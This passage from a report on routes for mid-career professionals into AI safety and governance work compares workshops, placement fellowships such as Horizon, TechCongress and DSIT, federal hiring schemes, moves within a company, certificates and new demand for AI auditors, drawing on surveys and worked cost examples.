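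The requirement also excludes the people who know least about the field, although Lateral aims to teach experienced people how it works. Those who gain most have done the reading but lack contacts. Giving them priority may be the right use of scarce places, because people can do the reading at home.

Less than two weeks before Lateral's programme, BlueDot's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. Participants read primary sources on AI's abilities and risks, argued for positions the organisers had assigned them, and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. Each drafted a memo on their career options and got feedback on their plans. Lateral's programme consisted mostly of talks and meetings, whereas BlueDot had participants practise the field's arguments, which is probably a better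 way to learn them. But Context Week ran from Monday to Thursday, so it required four days of leave, compared with one for Lateral's programme.

Neither organiser has published what participants did next, and BlueDot describes Context Week as a finished experiment. Evidence from other events is limited. Wache reported a survey taken four months after an earlier AI safety retreat, in which 36 people, about 54% of participants, responded. Of these, 26 had made useful connections, but only one had quit a job to move into AI safety. Lateral bases its case for workshops on the experience of younger people, including Brinton, who thinks a student retreat brought him into the field three months sooner. Someone with a mortgage and a notice period cannot change plans within weeks of an inspiring retreat, as a student can.

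80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a larger and more encouraging survey, by Coefficient Giving, of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% of them named a specific project to recruit or train people as one of the main influences on their path. However, the survey covered only people who had entered the field, so it cannot show how many others attended similar projects without getting in.

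Some programmes don't require participants to take leave from work. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offers mid-career people in London a series of meetups and working sessions, where they can try out real problems alongside people from the field. Regular Saturdays may suit a parent better than a week in California, and meeting repeatedly gives people in the field more chance to see how someone works.

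### Recruiting people by their record

All these programmes wait for people to apply. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) recommends that recruiters approach people instead. It argues that established professionals, unlike students, have a record that recruiters can judge in advance. Recruiters would invite the best to a short workshop and help those who wanted to change fields get a transition grant. They would then match each newcomer with a co-founder or a team of advisers who know the field and can add strategy to the newcomer's ability to run things.

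Praxis, a weekend in August 2026 for 40 of the most successful competitive debaters of the past two decades, is a model for direct recruitment. The organisers found the debaters through competition results and invited them directly. After the weekend, they helped interested participants with applications. 80,000 Hours has also restarted a headhunting programme.

Debaters are unusually easy to rank because tournaments publish their results. Recruiters could find security researchers through the flaws they have reported, and litigators through their cases. Civil servants would be harder to assess, since their best work is often confidential and credited to a minister. A recruiter would have to ask their former colleagues, which would bring back the reliance on personal networks that direct recruitment could otherwise reduce.

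The proposal recommends a broad workshop that covers several risks and leaves out the field's internal disputes, on the grounds that motivated people will learn the details later. It estimates that a week of reading and a weekend would teach an experienced person more or less enough. A sceptical commenter thought the amount needed depended on the job, and that operations staff might manage with the basics. Another comment warned that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. That concern is fairly strong for policy leads, who also have to be persuasive.

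*Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a separate two-week founder-matching programme in San Francisco for people who want to start AI safety organisations. The first two days of publicity produced five sign-ups, three of them spam, but the organisers eventually filled 30 places and turned good candidates away. The programme is too new to have results. Matching would let an experienced manager co-found an organisation instead of persuading an employer to hire them, but the new organisation would still have to convince a funder. A manager who does not understand the strategy also cannot easily tell when a partner has it wrong.

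### Do obstacles select for commitment?

The main objection to making entry easier is that the difficulty may select for people who care about the problem. Someone who studies for months without pay probably does, but someone flown to a workshop by a recruiter may just be curious. A commenter on the proposal doubted that recruiters could know beforehand who shared the field's aims, and warned against removing obstacles before understanding their effects.

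Because of those obstacles, Davidson writes, people spend months gaining credentials, proving themselves and meeting people, mostly in their own time and at their own expense, and many return to other work because they need an income. Mid-career and late-career people are more likely to drop out because they have more responsibilities and less flexibility. In *On-ramps for mid-career, non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, an editor with fifteen years in Russian-language media recalls that the routes into the field seemed to suit somebody younger and more academic, though they were not exactly closed.

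Months of unpaid effort can select for commitment and still exclude committed people who lack savings and free time. Suppose 200 equally capable people want to enter the field, 100 of them are committed, and half of each group have savings and free time. Suppose also that 80% of the committed people with savings get in, along with 20% of the committed people without savings, 20% of the uncommitted people with savings, and none of the uncommitted people without savings. Sixty people get in, and 50 of them are committed. The committed share has risen from 50% to 83%, but half of the committed people have been shut out, and 40 of the 50 who got in have savings.

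Suppose instead that 80% of committed people and 20% of the others pass a short test, regardless of their savings. The committed share of those admitted is almost as high, at 80%, and 80 committed people get in instead of 50. These numbers are invented, and the main disagreement is over whether a short test can be that accurate. Lateral's reviewers believed they could distinguish thoughtful applicants from those reciting the right words, but nobody has checked their judgement against what the applicants did later.

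Lateral's organisers like to see "costly signals" of commitment, such as attending a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. This can end up testing how much free time people have, because a parent with a demanding job could be committed and still be unable to do either. For experienced people, taking a large pay cut to make the move is often a better signal, since it is hard to fake.

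The case for keeping some obstacles is strongest for jobs that set strategy, though even there employers can ask about priorities directly. One commenter thought the best argument for fast recruitment was that AI systems may soon improve themselves. That could justify accepting long-term harm to the community for short-term gains, the commenter wrote, but the field should make that choice deliberately.

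## Fellowships and secondments that place people in government

A placement fellowship selects and trains people, then funds or arranges a fixed-term post for them in a host organisation. Unlike courses and workshops, it comes with a job, though the job usually ends after a year or two. In a secondment, a person works temporarily for another organisation while still employed by their own.

Fellowships and secondments make it less risky for an employer to try someone from another occupation. Government offices and small organisations have trouble judging unfamiliar careers and little time to train anyone. A fellowship programme has already interviewed the fellow, checked their references and taught them the basics of policy work, and it often pays their salary too. The host sees roughly 1,800 hours of the fellow's work in a year, whereas one senior applicant in *New talent is coming to AI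 safety* described work tests lasting eight hours. If the fellow is unsuitable, the host can let the post end on the planned date instead of dismissing them.

Newcomers earn a salary during a placement while they find out whether they like the work, and they get a supervisor who can later give them a reference. But a placement postpones some of their risk, because most fellows have to leave their old job and then face the job market again when the funding ends. A host that gets a skilled worker for free also has less reason to create a paid post.

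### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, places people who understand AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its fellowship has helped more than 100 specialists into such posts, according to the institute's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* describes the application process for the 2027 cohort. Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Applicants choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and answer written questions. Horizon then uses interviews, a short paid work test and reference checks. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. The fellowship doesn't require policy experience, but competitive applicants usually know their technology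 well from work, research or private study.

Training runs from January to March, and people can do it alongside a job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service describes it as ten weeks of part-time, remote study. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on technology policy.

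In April and May, fellows look for a host. They decide which organisations to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly all find a host. Funding begins only after a match, according to an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Hosts can refuse anyone, so fellows still have to persuade an employer, but they have a sponsor and some training, and the employer doesn't have to pay their salary.

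Placements usually start in the summer. The host supervises the fellow and decides what they work on, while Horizon pays. Some fellows can renew for a second term and may change hosts, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

| Level | Typical full-time experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
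| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with extensive leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

All fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The senior level is new for the 2027 cohort, and Horizon expects senior fellows to lead areas of work and advise senior decision-makers.

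The order of the steps particularly helps people in mid-career, because someone who applied in August 2026 can keep their job until the following summer and resign only once a host has agreed to take them. The compliance manager in the earlier hypothetical budget resigned before applying and lost $135,000 in pay and pension contributions over a successful ten-month search. Horizon's process takes about as long but mostly takes up evenings and a weekend. The manager would also earn at least $40,000 a year more as a senior fellow than in the old job, though only for a fixed term and only if the family could live in Washington.

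The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. Its 2025 call for applications, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, gave a figure of 100%, but that included people who went on to graduate programmes. Counting different outcomes could explain the whole difference, so the lower figure is not evidence that results have got worse.

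The figure is encouraging, but it has limits for career changers. Horizon does not say how soon after the fellowship people found these roles or how long they stayed. The figure includes jobs in biotechnology policy as well as AI governance. Horizon also selects people who are good at their work and want a policy career, and there is no comparison group to show how many would have found such a job anyway. Most importantly, no senior fellow has started yet, so the figure covers only people from the less experienced levels.

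In the summer of 2026 Horizon also launched a quicker programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The White House had just issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that gave several agencies new duties on AI security. Some of those agencies had at most a handful of full-time AI staff, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, so one more expert could noticeably increase what an office could do.

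Horizon's ordinary fellowship teaches policy work to newcomers, whereas its AI Rapid Response Fellowship recruits people who can contribute from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists two levels. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically have at least 10 to 15 years and start at $250,000. Relevant experience includes running a team at a security firm or an AI start-up, so a security manager who has never worked in government could qualify. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance. None of these fellows can have finished a full year yet.

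### Horizon's Career Accelerator

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's Career Accelerator helps people find their own roles in US AI policy instead of placing them. It suits those who want a permanent or part-time job, or who are not ready to move to Washington for a year. The current round runs online from September 2026 to May 2027. According to Horizon's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and everything else typically takes less than two hours a week.

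Each participant gets a mentor who works in policy, career advice, feedback on applications and introductions to hiring managers. Horizon also tells participants about vacancies that employers have not advertised. The introductions and unadvertised vacancies are probably the most valuable to experienced outsiders, because many senior jobs go to people the employer already knows.

Participants can also ask the Horizon Institute for Public Service for money. It will consider up to $100,000 per person for unpaid or badly paid policy work, courses, conferences, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. One of its examples of a good applicant is a mid-career professional who needs money and contacts for a transition of three to 12 months. An earlier version of the programme described this transition as lasting three to six months. The longer period is more realistic, since one person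 80,000 Hours profiled took 17 months to find a job.

Most participants are unlikely to receive anything near the maximum. The accelerator started in April 2025, had 45 participants in its second cohort and had approved 15 grants by early 2026. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advertisement, lists targets of 100 to 150 participants and more than $1 million in grants a year, or roughly $7,000 to $10,000 per participant. If a third of participants received a grant, the average grant would be $20,000 to $30,000, which would cover a family's expenses for a few months but not replace a senior salary for a year.

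The short application consists of a CV and answers of up to 200 words each. Horizon sometimes follows up with an interview, a paid work test and reference checks. People who want funding also write a proposal of about 1,000 words, which they can submit later. Horizon requires no minimum experience but prefers applicants who have already engaged with AI or public policy. It cannot sponsor visas.

Unlike BlueDot's transition grants, the accelerator does not require people to give up their jobs, so they risk little by trying it. A lawyer could take part in the evenings, meet several employers, and request money only if an unpaid post came up. The evidence that the programme works consists of testimonials, so its effectiveness is harder to judge. One scientist said it made a move into technology policy possible, and another participant had expected the change to take years but started a policy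 career within months.

### TechCongress

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in the US Congress since 2015, including 15 who started in January 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The first class, in 2016, had two.

Applicants write essays and a policy memo, and those who advance go through several rounds of interviews. TechCongress sends them a guide to each round, tells them how many people it is interviewing, and warns them before it contacts referees. Applicants to AI safety organisations have complained about not getting this kind of information. TechCongress allows AI tools, but Khan writes that reviewers notice when people use AI for personal questions or long passages.

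In its early years, TechCongress looked for technologists with degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since accepted journalists, geneticists, economists and public health researchers, and for 2026 it also looked for people with legal experience or a record of running programmes. That makes the fellowship more accessible to lawyers and officials. However, its newer specialisms are in subjects such as energy, the delivery of public benefits and science funding, so a place doesn't guarantee work on AI.

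TechCongress once had a single fellowship for everyone, but later added a senior level for people with at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. According to TechCongress's *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, senior fellows choose a host with TechCongress's help, then work there from January to December and report to someone such as a chief of staff. They research policy, write legislation, prepare hearings and build coalitions. Applicants don't need experience of government, but they must be US citizens, with an exception for some people who came to the country as children.

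TechCongress pays senior fellows a stipend of $96,750, plus up to $425 a month towards health insurance and modest allowances for moving, travel and the first month's accommodation. The compliance manager on $150,000 would give up more than $50,000 for the year. Horizon pays its senior fellows about twice as much as TechCongress for similar work in the same city. TechCongress has closed applications for the January 2026 intake, and Khan doesn't mention a separate senior level in the invitation to apply for 2027, so experienced applicants should ask which terms would apply to them.

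In 2024 TechCongress also tried placing experienced people in federal agencies. Its *AI Security Fellowship* offered several technologists with at least seven years' experience a year's work carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Placements were due to start in August or September. President Trump revoked the order the following January, before any of the placements could have finished. A fellow in an agency depends on the current government's priorities, and a one-year post leaves little time to recover if they change.

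By December 2025, 35 of the 130 people TechCongress had placed (27%) had become congressional staff, including five from that year's class (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*). One of the five advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another works on technology exports for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The 27% isn't directly comparable with Horizon's 90%, because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress, whereas Horizon counts any full-time role in policy or government, including at think tanks and federal agencies.

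About one TechCongress fellow in four stayed on in Congress, so someone who resigns from a job to become a fellow will probably need to spend part of the year looking for work elsewhere. TechCongress set out to show congressional offices that technical staff are worth paying for, and some offices evidently agree. Free labour from fellows apparently does not always stop an office from creating a job.

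### A year in a congressional office

An outside evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr 2018), gives a better idea of what fellows do. Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). The evaluation covered why offices took fellows, how fellows learned the work, which methods they used and how party politics affected them. Shorr wrote that it "did not focus on judging performance", and put some suggested improvements in a separate, confidential report. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of how placements work, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed.

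Seven of the ten fellows had drafted letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings and five had taken part in meetings with visitors. Only two mentioned bills, which take longer and are harder to influence. Fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists because they could tell when a claim about technology was wrong, which a security engineer with fifteen years' experience could do from the first week.

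Learning how an office works took longer, but fellows and supervisors described people taking on substantial responsibility within one or two months. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to make legally required updates to its privacy protections. Another took over a departed colleague's work after two months. A third admitted creating extra work at first, because colleagues had to correct mistakes, and said most of the learning came from watching the office and taking on small tasks.

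These accounts support the view, held by some people in *AI safety is maturing*, that a capable outsider could become useful within weeks. But the fellows had an orientation, busy colleagues to copy and a supervisor to catch their errors. They were also learning congressional procedure rather than the strategy of a whole field.

One fellow with a lot of policy experience attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist", able to break a problem into manageable parts. Another, with no policy experience, saw congressional staff spend their days in conversation and at first thought they were only pretending to work. The fellow later understood that staff used those conversations to compare competing views before advising someone powerful. People who have managed large organisations may find this adjustment easier than engineers do, though Shorr did not compare the two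 groups.

One office kept fellows away from partisan subjects altogether, while a supervisor elsewhere thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed. Another supervisor said fellows often failed to ask whether a good policy would attract attention or make a difference to voters at home. The choice of host office also matters a great deal. Some fellows ended up in offices where colleagues competed for credit from the boss, and fellows urged TechCongress to give blunter advice about where to go.

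### A part-time secondment in Britain

The DSIT Fellowship, run by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a 12-month part-time secondment for mid-career and late-career experts who want to keep their jobs. The fourth cohort, due to start in autumn 2026, included eight AI placements, among them posts on frontier AI, copyright, computing power, the labour market and regulatory reform.

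The application takes much less work than most in this field. Candidates write a statement of up to 300 words and can apply for as many placements as they like. The host team then invites promising candidates to a "matching conversation", which requires no preparation. Successful applicants help design their own placement. During the year they get an induction, quarterly events with the other fellows and some civil service training.

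DSIT reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, up to the pay of an equivalent civil servant. In an invented example, a company pays an expert £120,000 a year, an equivalent civil servant earns £65,000, and the expert spends two days a week at DSIT. The company recovers £26,000 of the £48,000 it pays for those days and bears the remaining £22,000. A university may agree more readily than a bank because its salaries are closer to civil service pay, so it has less of a shortfall to cover. The fellow keeps their salary, pension and seniority, and has no gap on their CV if the year goes badly.

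DSIT's eligibility rules exclude many experienced people. Applicants must have an employment contract and pay tax through their employer's payroll. This rules out consultants who own a company and take their pay as dividends, as well as sole traders. It also rules out most law firm partners, because they are self-employed for tax purposes, and anyone who has already resigned to look for work in AI governance.

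Applicants must also have a direct affiliation, for example as a fellow or award-holder, with one of nine partner bodies, which include the Royal Society, the British Academy, the trade association TechUK and the British Computer Society. The list suits academics, engineers and people at technology companies, but includes no professional body for practising lawyers, accountants or auditors. A compliance lawyer at an insurance company would probably fail on this rule alone, even if they knew AI regulation well. DSIT is less strict about nationality than most government employers, since fellows need only the right to work in Britain and an employer there.

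Fellows work part-time and have a job to return to, and nobody expects a vacancy to follow. This makes the secondment safe, but also less likely to change anyone's career. DSIT promotes the scheme to employers partly by saying that their staff will return with new skills and contacts in government. This exchange of knowledge is worthwhile, but two fellows' accounts of their secondments do not mention leaving their employers. Andy Harrison of the defence company QinetiQ, who had worked with data and AI for three decades, brought practical experience to the department's data protection team. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth worked part-time on AI risk and moved to what was then the AI Safety Institute when the department reorganised.

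A secondee who later wanted to move would still have some advantages over other outsiders, including a referee in the civil service and a year's experience of how it works. But they would normally have to compete for a permanent post like anyone else. For someone unsure whether government work suits them, a part-time secondment is probably the serious test that requires the least commitment. Someone who has already decided to move would do better with a full-time placement.

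Outside funding can also bring outside influence. In July 2025 the British government announced a 12-month Open-Source AI Fellowship, which Meta funded with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute (Horton, 2025, *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*). The fellows build AI tools for the public sector and do not work on AI governance. If an AI company paid for people who drafted the rules on AI, the conflict of interest would be serious. TechCongress required its AI security fellows to sign a statement that they had no such conflict, including any arising from the financial interests of their partners and dependants.

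### One assessment for many employers

The US government's Presidential Management Fellowship used a single assessment to make people with recent advanced degrees eligible for posts at many agencies. It began in 1977 under a different name, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, ran it for most of its history. Any participating agency could appoint a finalist to a two-year post with training, and could make the fellow permanent afterwards without another open competition. President Trump abolished the scheme in February 2025.

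A shared assessment would save experienced applicants to AI governance jobs a great deal of time. If 300 people each apply to five employers and spend four hours on every application, they spend 6,000 hours in total. An eight-hour shared assessment would take them 2,400. Employers would save time as well, and a lawyer with no contacts in the field would have a result that every employer understood.

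The fellowship would be hard to copy, partly because it served a single government. Federal agencies had common pay grades and a legal power to appoint finalists. A think tank, a state regulator and a bank share neither, and nobody can make them accept each other's judgement. The law often requires public bodies to run their own hiring competitions. AI safety organisations also disagree about whether commitment or competence should come first, so they would struggle to agree on what to test.

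The candidates would also be harder to compare than recent graduates, who have short records and can reasonably take the same test. A fair assessment of a litigator, a penetration tester and a deputy director from a transport ministry would need different tasks for each, and experienced people to mark them. Even in the federal scheme, finalists had to find an agency that wanted them, and some never found one.

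Mistakes in a shared assessment would also affect every employer that used it. If five employers each wrongly rejected half of all suitable candidates, and did so independently, all five would reject only about 3% of them (0.5⁵). If the five relied on one assessment with the same error rate, all five would reject half. The assessment would have to be far more accurate than the hiring it replaced, or people would need the chance to retake it. Horizon's approach is a sensible compromise, because one selection process gives fellows access to many hosts, but each host makes its own decision and people whom Horizon rejects can apply elsewhere.

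### Recruitment by governments themselves

OPM launched US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technology workers directly into federal agencies for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 were at work by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000 for the first cohort. OPM had started offering candidates to agencies in about April. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and by June only about 60 were at work.

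Tech Force has started slowly despite its central application and review process, which shows that a common assessment does not remove every obstacle to hiring. The chief information officer of the Department of Energy complained that onboarding took too long even after Tech Force had found people. Another official wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave afterwards. OPM still expects to reach its goal.

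The scheme is for early-career workers, however, so it does little for people in mid-career, and many of its engineers will work on government technology instead of rules for AI. Federal policy favours younger recruits more generally. In August 2026 OPM set a government-wide goal for at least 33% of external hires to be in early career (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That leaves up to two-thirds of external hiring for others, but nobody has set a comparable goal for experienced people.

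Temporary federal posts also lack a reliable route to permanent ones. Newhouse (2026) reported in November, in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, that a bill in the House of Representatives would give technology fellows a faster path from their two-year posts to permanent jobs. If the bill became law, it would restore part of what the Presidential Management Fellowship offered.

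Experienced specialists can enter by other legal routes, each with a drawback. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report by the Institute for Law & AI on bringing experts into government during an emergency, examines three of them:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of borrowing someone from another organisation, but it excludes for-profit companies. A non-profit can lend a security researcher in this way, while an AI company cannot.
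- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from the private sector, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost with another employer, so a well-paid specialist may face a large pay cut.

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, and security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules can add to the delay. An experienced person who wants a federal post should start applying well before leaving another job. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that OPM had also created ways for private-sector workers to gain experience in government, which raises the same conflict-of-interest questions.

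LawAI recommended a national reserve of experts whom the government has vetted in advance and can call on in a crisis. In 2026 the White House told OPM to create a similar reserve, the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", which Horizon still described as forthcoming that summer. Reservists would presumably stay in their usual jobs most of the time, so the reserve could suit senior people who cannot take a year away, but it would seldom lead to a new career.

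The European evidence is more about the jobs on offer than the people who took them. Vacancies at the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute do not show how many recruits came from long careers elsewhere or how many stayed.

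## Moving within a company, and professional certificates

After most grants, courses and fellowships, people still have to apply to an employer who has never seen them work. Employees in a company's privacy, legal, risk or security team can sometimes avoid this by taking on AI duties in their current job, though a new title and higher pay may come later or not at all. This route leads mainly to corporate AI governance, where people deal with ordinary uses of AI far more often than with the catastrophic risks that concern AI safety organisations.

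### How a job changes from the inside

In a hypothetical case, the claims department of an insurance company wants to buy an AI tool that sorts claims by urgency. Company rules already require a privacy assessment for new software that handles customers' data, so the request goes to the privacy manager. The standard form has no questions about AI, so the manager adds some, such as how often the tool makes mistakes and whether a claims handler can overrule it. Other departments then submit their own tools. After ten assessments, the manager has the beginnings of an inventory of the company's AI systems. When the directors set up an AI committee, they need someone who knows which AI systems the company uses. A year later, the manager asks to have AI governance added to the job description.

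This manager didn't have to find an advertisement or get past a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a CV, because the work came up before anyone thought of it as a job. The manager's boss has seen years of their work, which is better evidence than a work test or reference. Unfamiliar vocabulary also matters less, since the company mostly needs someone who knows its systems, suppliers and staff. The manager keeps their salary and pension, and the family doesn't have to move. If the AI work ends, the manager still has the privacy job.

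An internal move also provides experience that is very hard for outsiders to get. The bank BMO required experience in responsible AI governance, which people normally get only by holding such a job. The insurance manager gains that experience with each assessment, and could apply for a post like BMO's after two or three years.

However, an internal move is possible only if the employer uses AI or plans to, and the employee's present work has some connection with it. Managers who hand out new duties informally may also favour the people they already notice. And a company can add AI duties without removing old ones. ISACA, an association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, and half the respondents expected a budget cut within 12 months.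 Anyone in such a team should try to agree on what they will stop doing before accepting AI work.

In the same survey, respondents' top recommendation for closing skills gaps was to train interested colleagues from other departments to move into privacy work. An IT engineer could therefore join the privacy team first and take on AI reviews from there. ISACA sells training and certificates, so it has a financial interest in this recommendation.

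### What the IAPP's surveys found

The privacy association IAPP has published the most detailed figures on how companies staff this work. In its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI. But "working on" could mean anything from a draft policy to a full department, and only 39% had an AI governance committee.

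In a report for the IAPP and the AI governance company Credo AI, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) used a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories, along with case studies of seven companies. They found that companies usually begin by giving the work to existing staff, then hire or promote senior managers to lead it. Many of the newer programmes in the case studies hired managers with experience in a related field such as privacy.

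Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams also had it in 22%. IT had it in 17% and security in only 5%. But 53% of respondents said the security function had or would get additional AI duties, compared with 25% for audit and internal control. The IAPP probably surveyed a disproportionate number of privacy professionals, which would exaggerate privacy teams' share of the work.

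Almost all respondents (98%) expected their organisation to need more people for AI governance. On average, they thought it would have to assign 9.8 people to the work over the following year, yet only 8% of organisations were recruiting. Companies probably planned to use people they already employed. Some may have lacked the money to hire, or planned to advertise later, but neither would have helped an outside applicant at the time.

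The survey is weaker evidence of a shortage of governance staff. Only 23.5% of respondents named finding "qualified AI professionals" as a significant challenge in delivering AI, according to the IAPP, and that phrase could easily include engineers.

The IAPP's later salary survey suggests that people who combine privacy and AI work earn more. Kanthasamy and Jones's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* is based on a 27-question survey that more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered in March and April 2025.

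| Area of work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Both | $169,700 |

Companies may give AI duties to people who are already senior, so the $46,700 gap between the first and last rows does not show how much a privacy manager's pay would rise after taking on those duties. Suppose senior staff earn $180,000 and junior staff $110,000, whether or not they work on AI. If three-quarters of the people with AI duties are senior, but only a quarter of the others are, the people with AI duties will earn $35,000 more on average, even though the duties add nothing to anyone's pay. Differences between countries and industries could have a similar effect.

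### AI duties in privacy job advertisements

Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, studied what American employers ask for in privacy jobs. They collected 2,254 postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025 and kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related title and described privacy duties.

The researchers first used a program to search each posting for terms on prepared lists of laws, certificates, skills and AI vocabulary. They read 100 postings to find terms missing from the lists, but did not measure the program's accuracy. They then used BERTopic, which converts each text into numbers representing its meaning and groups texts with similar numbers. After comparing the keywords and typical postings in each group, they agreed on a label for it.

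AI language appeared in 51% of the postings, but only 68 job titles (6%) contained "AI". Some of these were familiar titles with AI added, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". BERTopic produced 18 groups, and AI work was split between several of them. Two small groups, together less than 6% of the postings, concentrated on AI. One covered monitoring the risks of AI models and the other covered legal work on AI products. AI also appeared in a group on data governance.

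These results are consistent with employers adding AI governance to privacy jobs. They do not show that separate AI governance jobs are rare, because Yener and colleagues searched for privacy titles, which excluded most advertisements for those jobs. The 51% may include advertisements that mention AI only to describe the employer's products, because a word search cannot separate these from advertisements for work overseeing AI. The researchers also had no comparable figure for other professions. If advertisements for accountants mention AI just as often, the 51% is weak evidence about privacy work in particular.

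The study is still useful to a privacy specialist whose employer has no AI work. They can apply for an ordinary privacy job with some AI duties at another company, where their experience will count in full. About 35% of the postings asked for four to six years of experience and 29% for one to three. Someone with fifteen years would meet most of these requirements but might have to accept a less senior post.

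### What certificates and courses add

The IAPP sells training and a certificate in this field, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The exam covers how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply to them, and how organisations should oversee the AI they build or buy. *AI governance professionals*, by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, marked the sale of the 10,000th AIGP training. This figure doesn't show how many people passed the exam or found a job.

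Passing the exam shows that someone knows the vocabulary and the main rules, but not whether they could persuade a product team to delay a launch. The insurance manager's boss already knows from experience whether the manager could do that, so the certificate would mainly help the manager argue for being given the AI duties over a colleague. It may be more useful to an outside applicant whose CV has nothing else about AI. AI safety organisations probably give it little weight, because they look for knowledge of extreme risks and a commitment to reducing them.

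Employers rarely asked for the AIGP in the postings that Yener and colleagues collected. It appeared 16 times, compared with 373 for the Certified Information Privacy Professional, the IAPP's much older privacy certificate. The AIGP was still new in the summer of 2025 and may have become more common since. Demand for the older certificate shows that employers can come to expect a credential like this.

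In the IAPP's salary survey, people with one of its certificates generally had a higher median salary than people with none, and those with several earned more still. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that this does not necessarily prove cause and effect, but conclude that employees with extra qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations". The figures do not support that conclusion, because companies may pay for courses for the staff they already value most, and well-paid people can more easily afford the fees. The IAPP also earns money from the certificates. A fairer test would compare people who took the exam with people who did not but had the same experience, employer and seniority.

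King's College London's *The Leadership Skill No One Was Trained For* (2026) describes a five-day, in-person executive course in July 2026 for compliance officers, senior managers, company lawyers and board members. Participants work through realistic cases and practise red-teaming (deliberately looking for ways a system could cause harm). They leave with documents they can adapt at work, including a governance plan, a questionnaire for AI suppliers and risk-management templates based on international and American standards.

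The course is aimed at people who already have to make decisions about AI. The insurance manager could use the supplier questionnaire at work straight away, but an unemployed applicant would have no company to use it in. King's gives no figures on participants' later careers. Anyone considering a course or certificate to get a new job should first check how many of the advertisements they want to answer list it as a qualification. Someone moving within a company can ask the employer to pay.

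### New demand for auditors

Companies will soon need more people to check AI developers' safety practices. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that had no deadlines, but they agreed on some in early December. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor and set up its own safety monitoring team by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

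A deadline less than four weeks away leaves no time to train newcomers, so the first contracts will probably go to firms that already assess security or AI systems. An experienced auditor at one of these firms may be able to move into this work without changing employer. The standards that auditors should meet are less clear. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discusses who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain if developers had to use accredited auditors.

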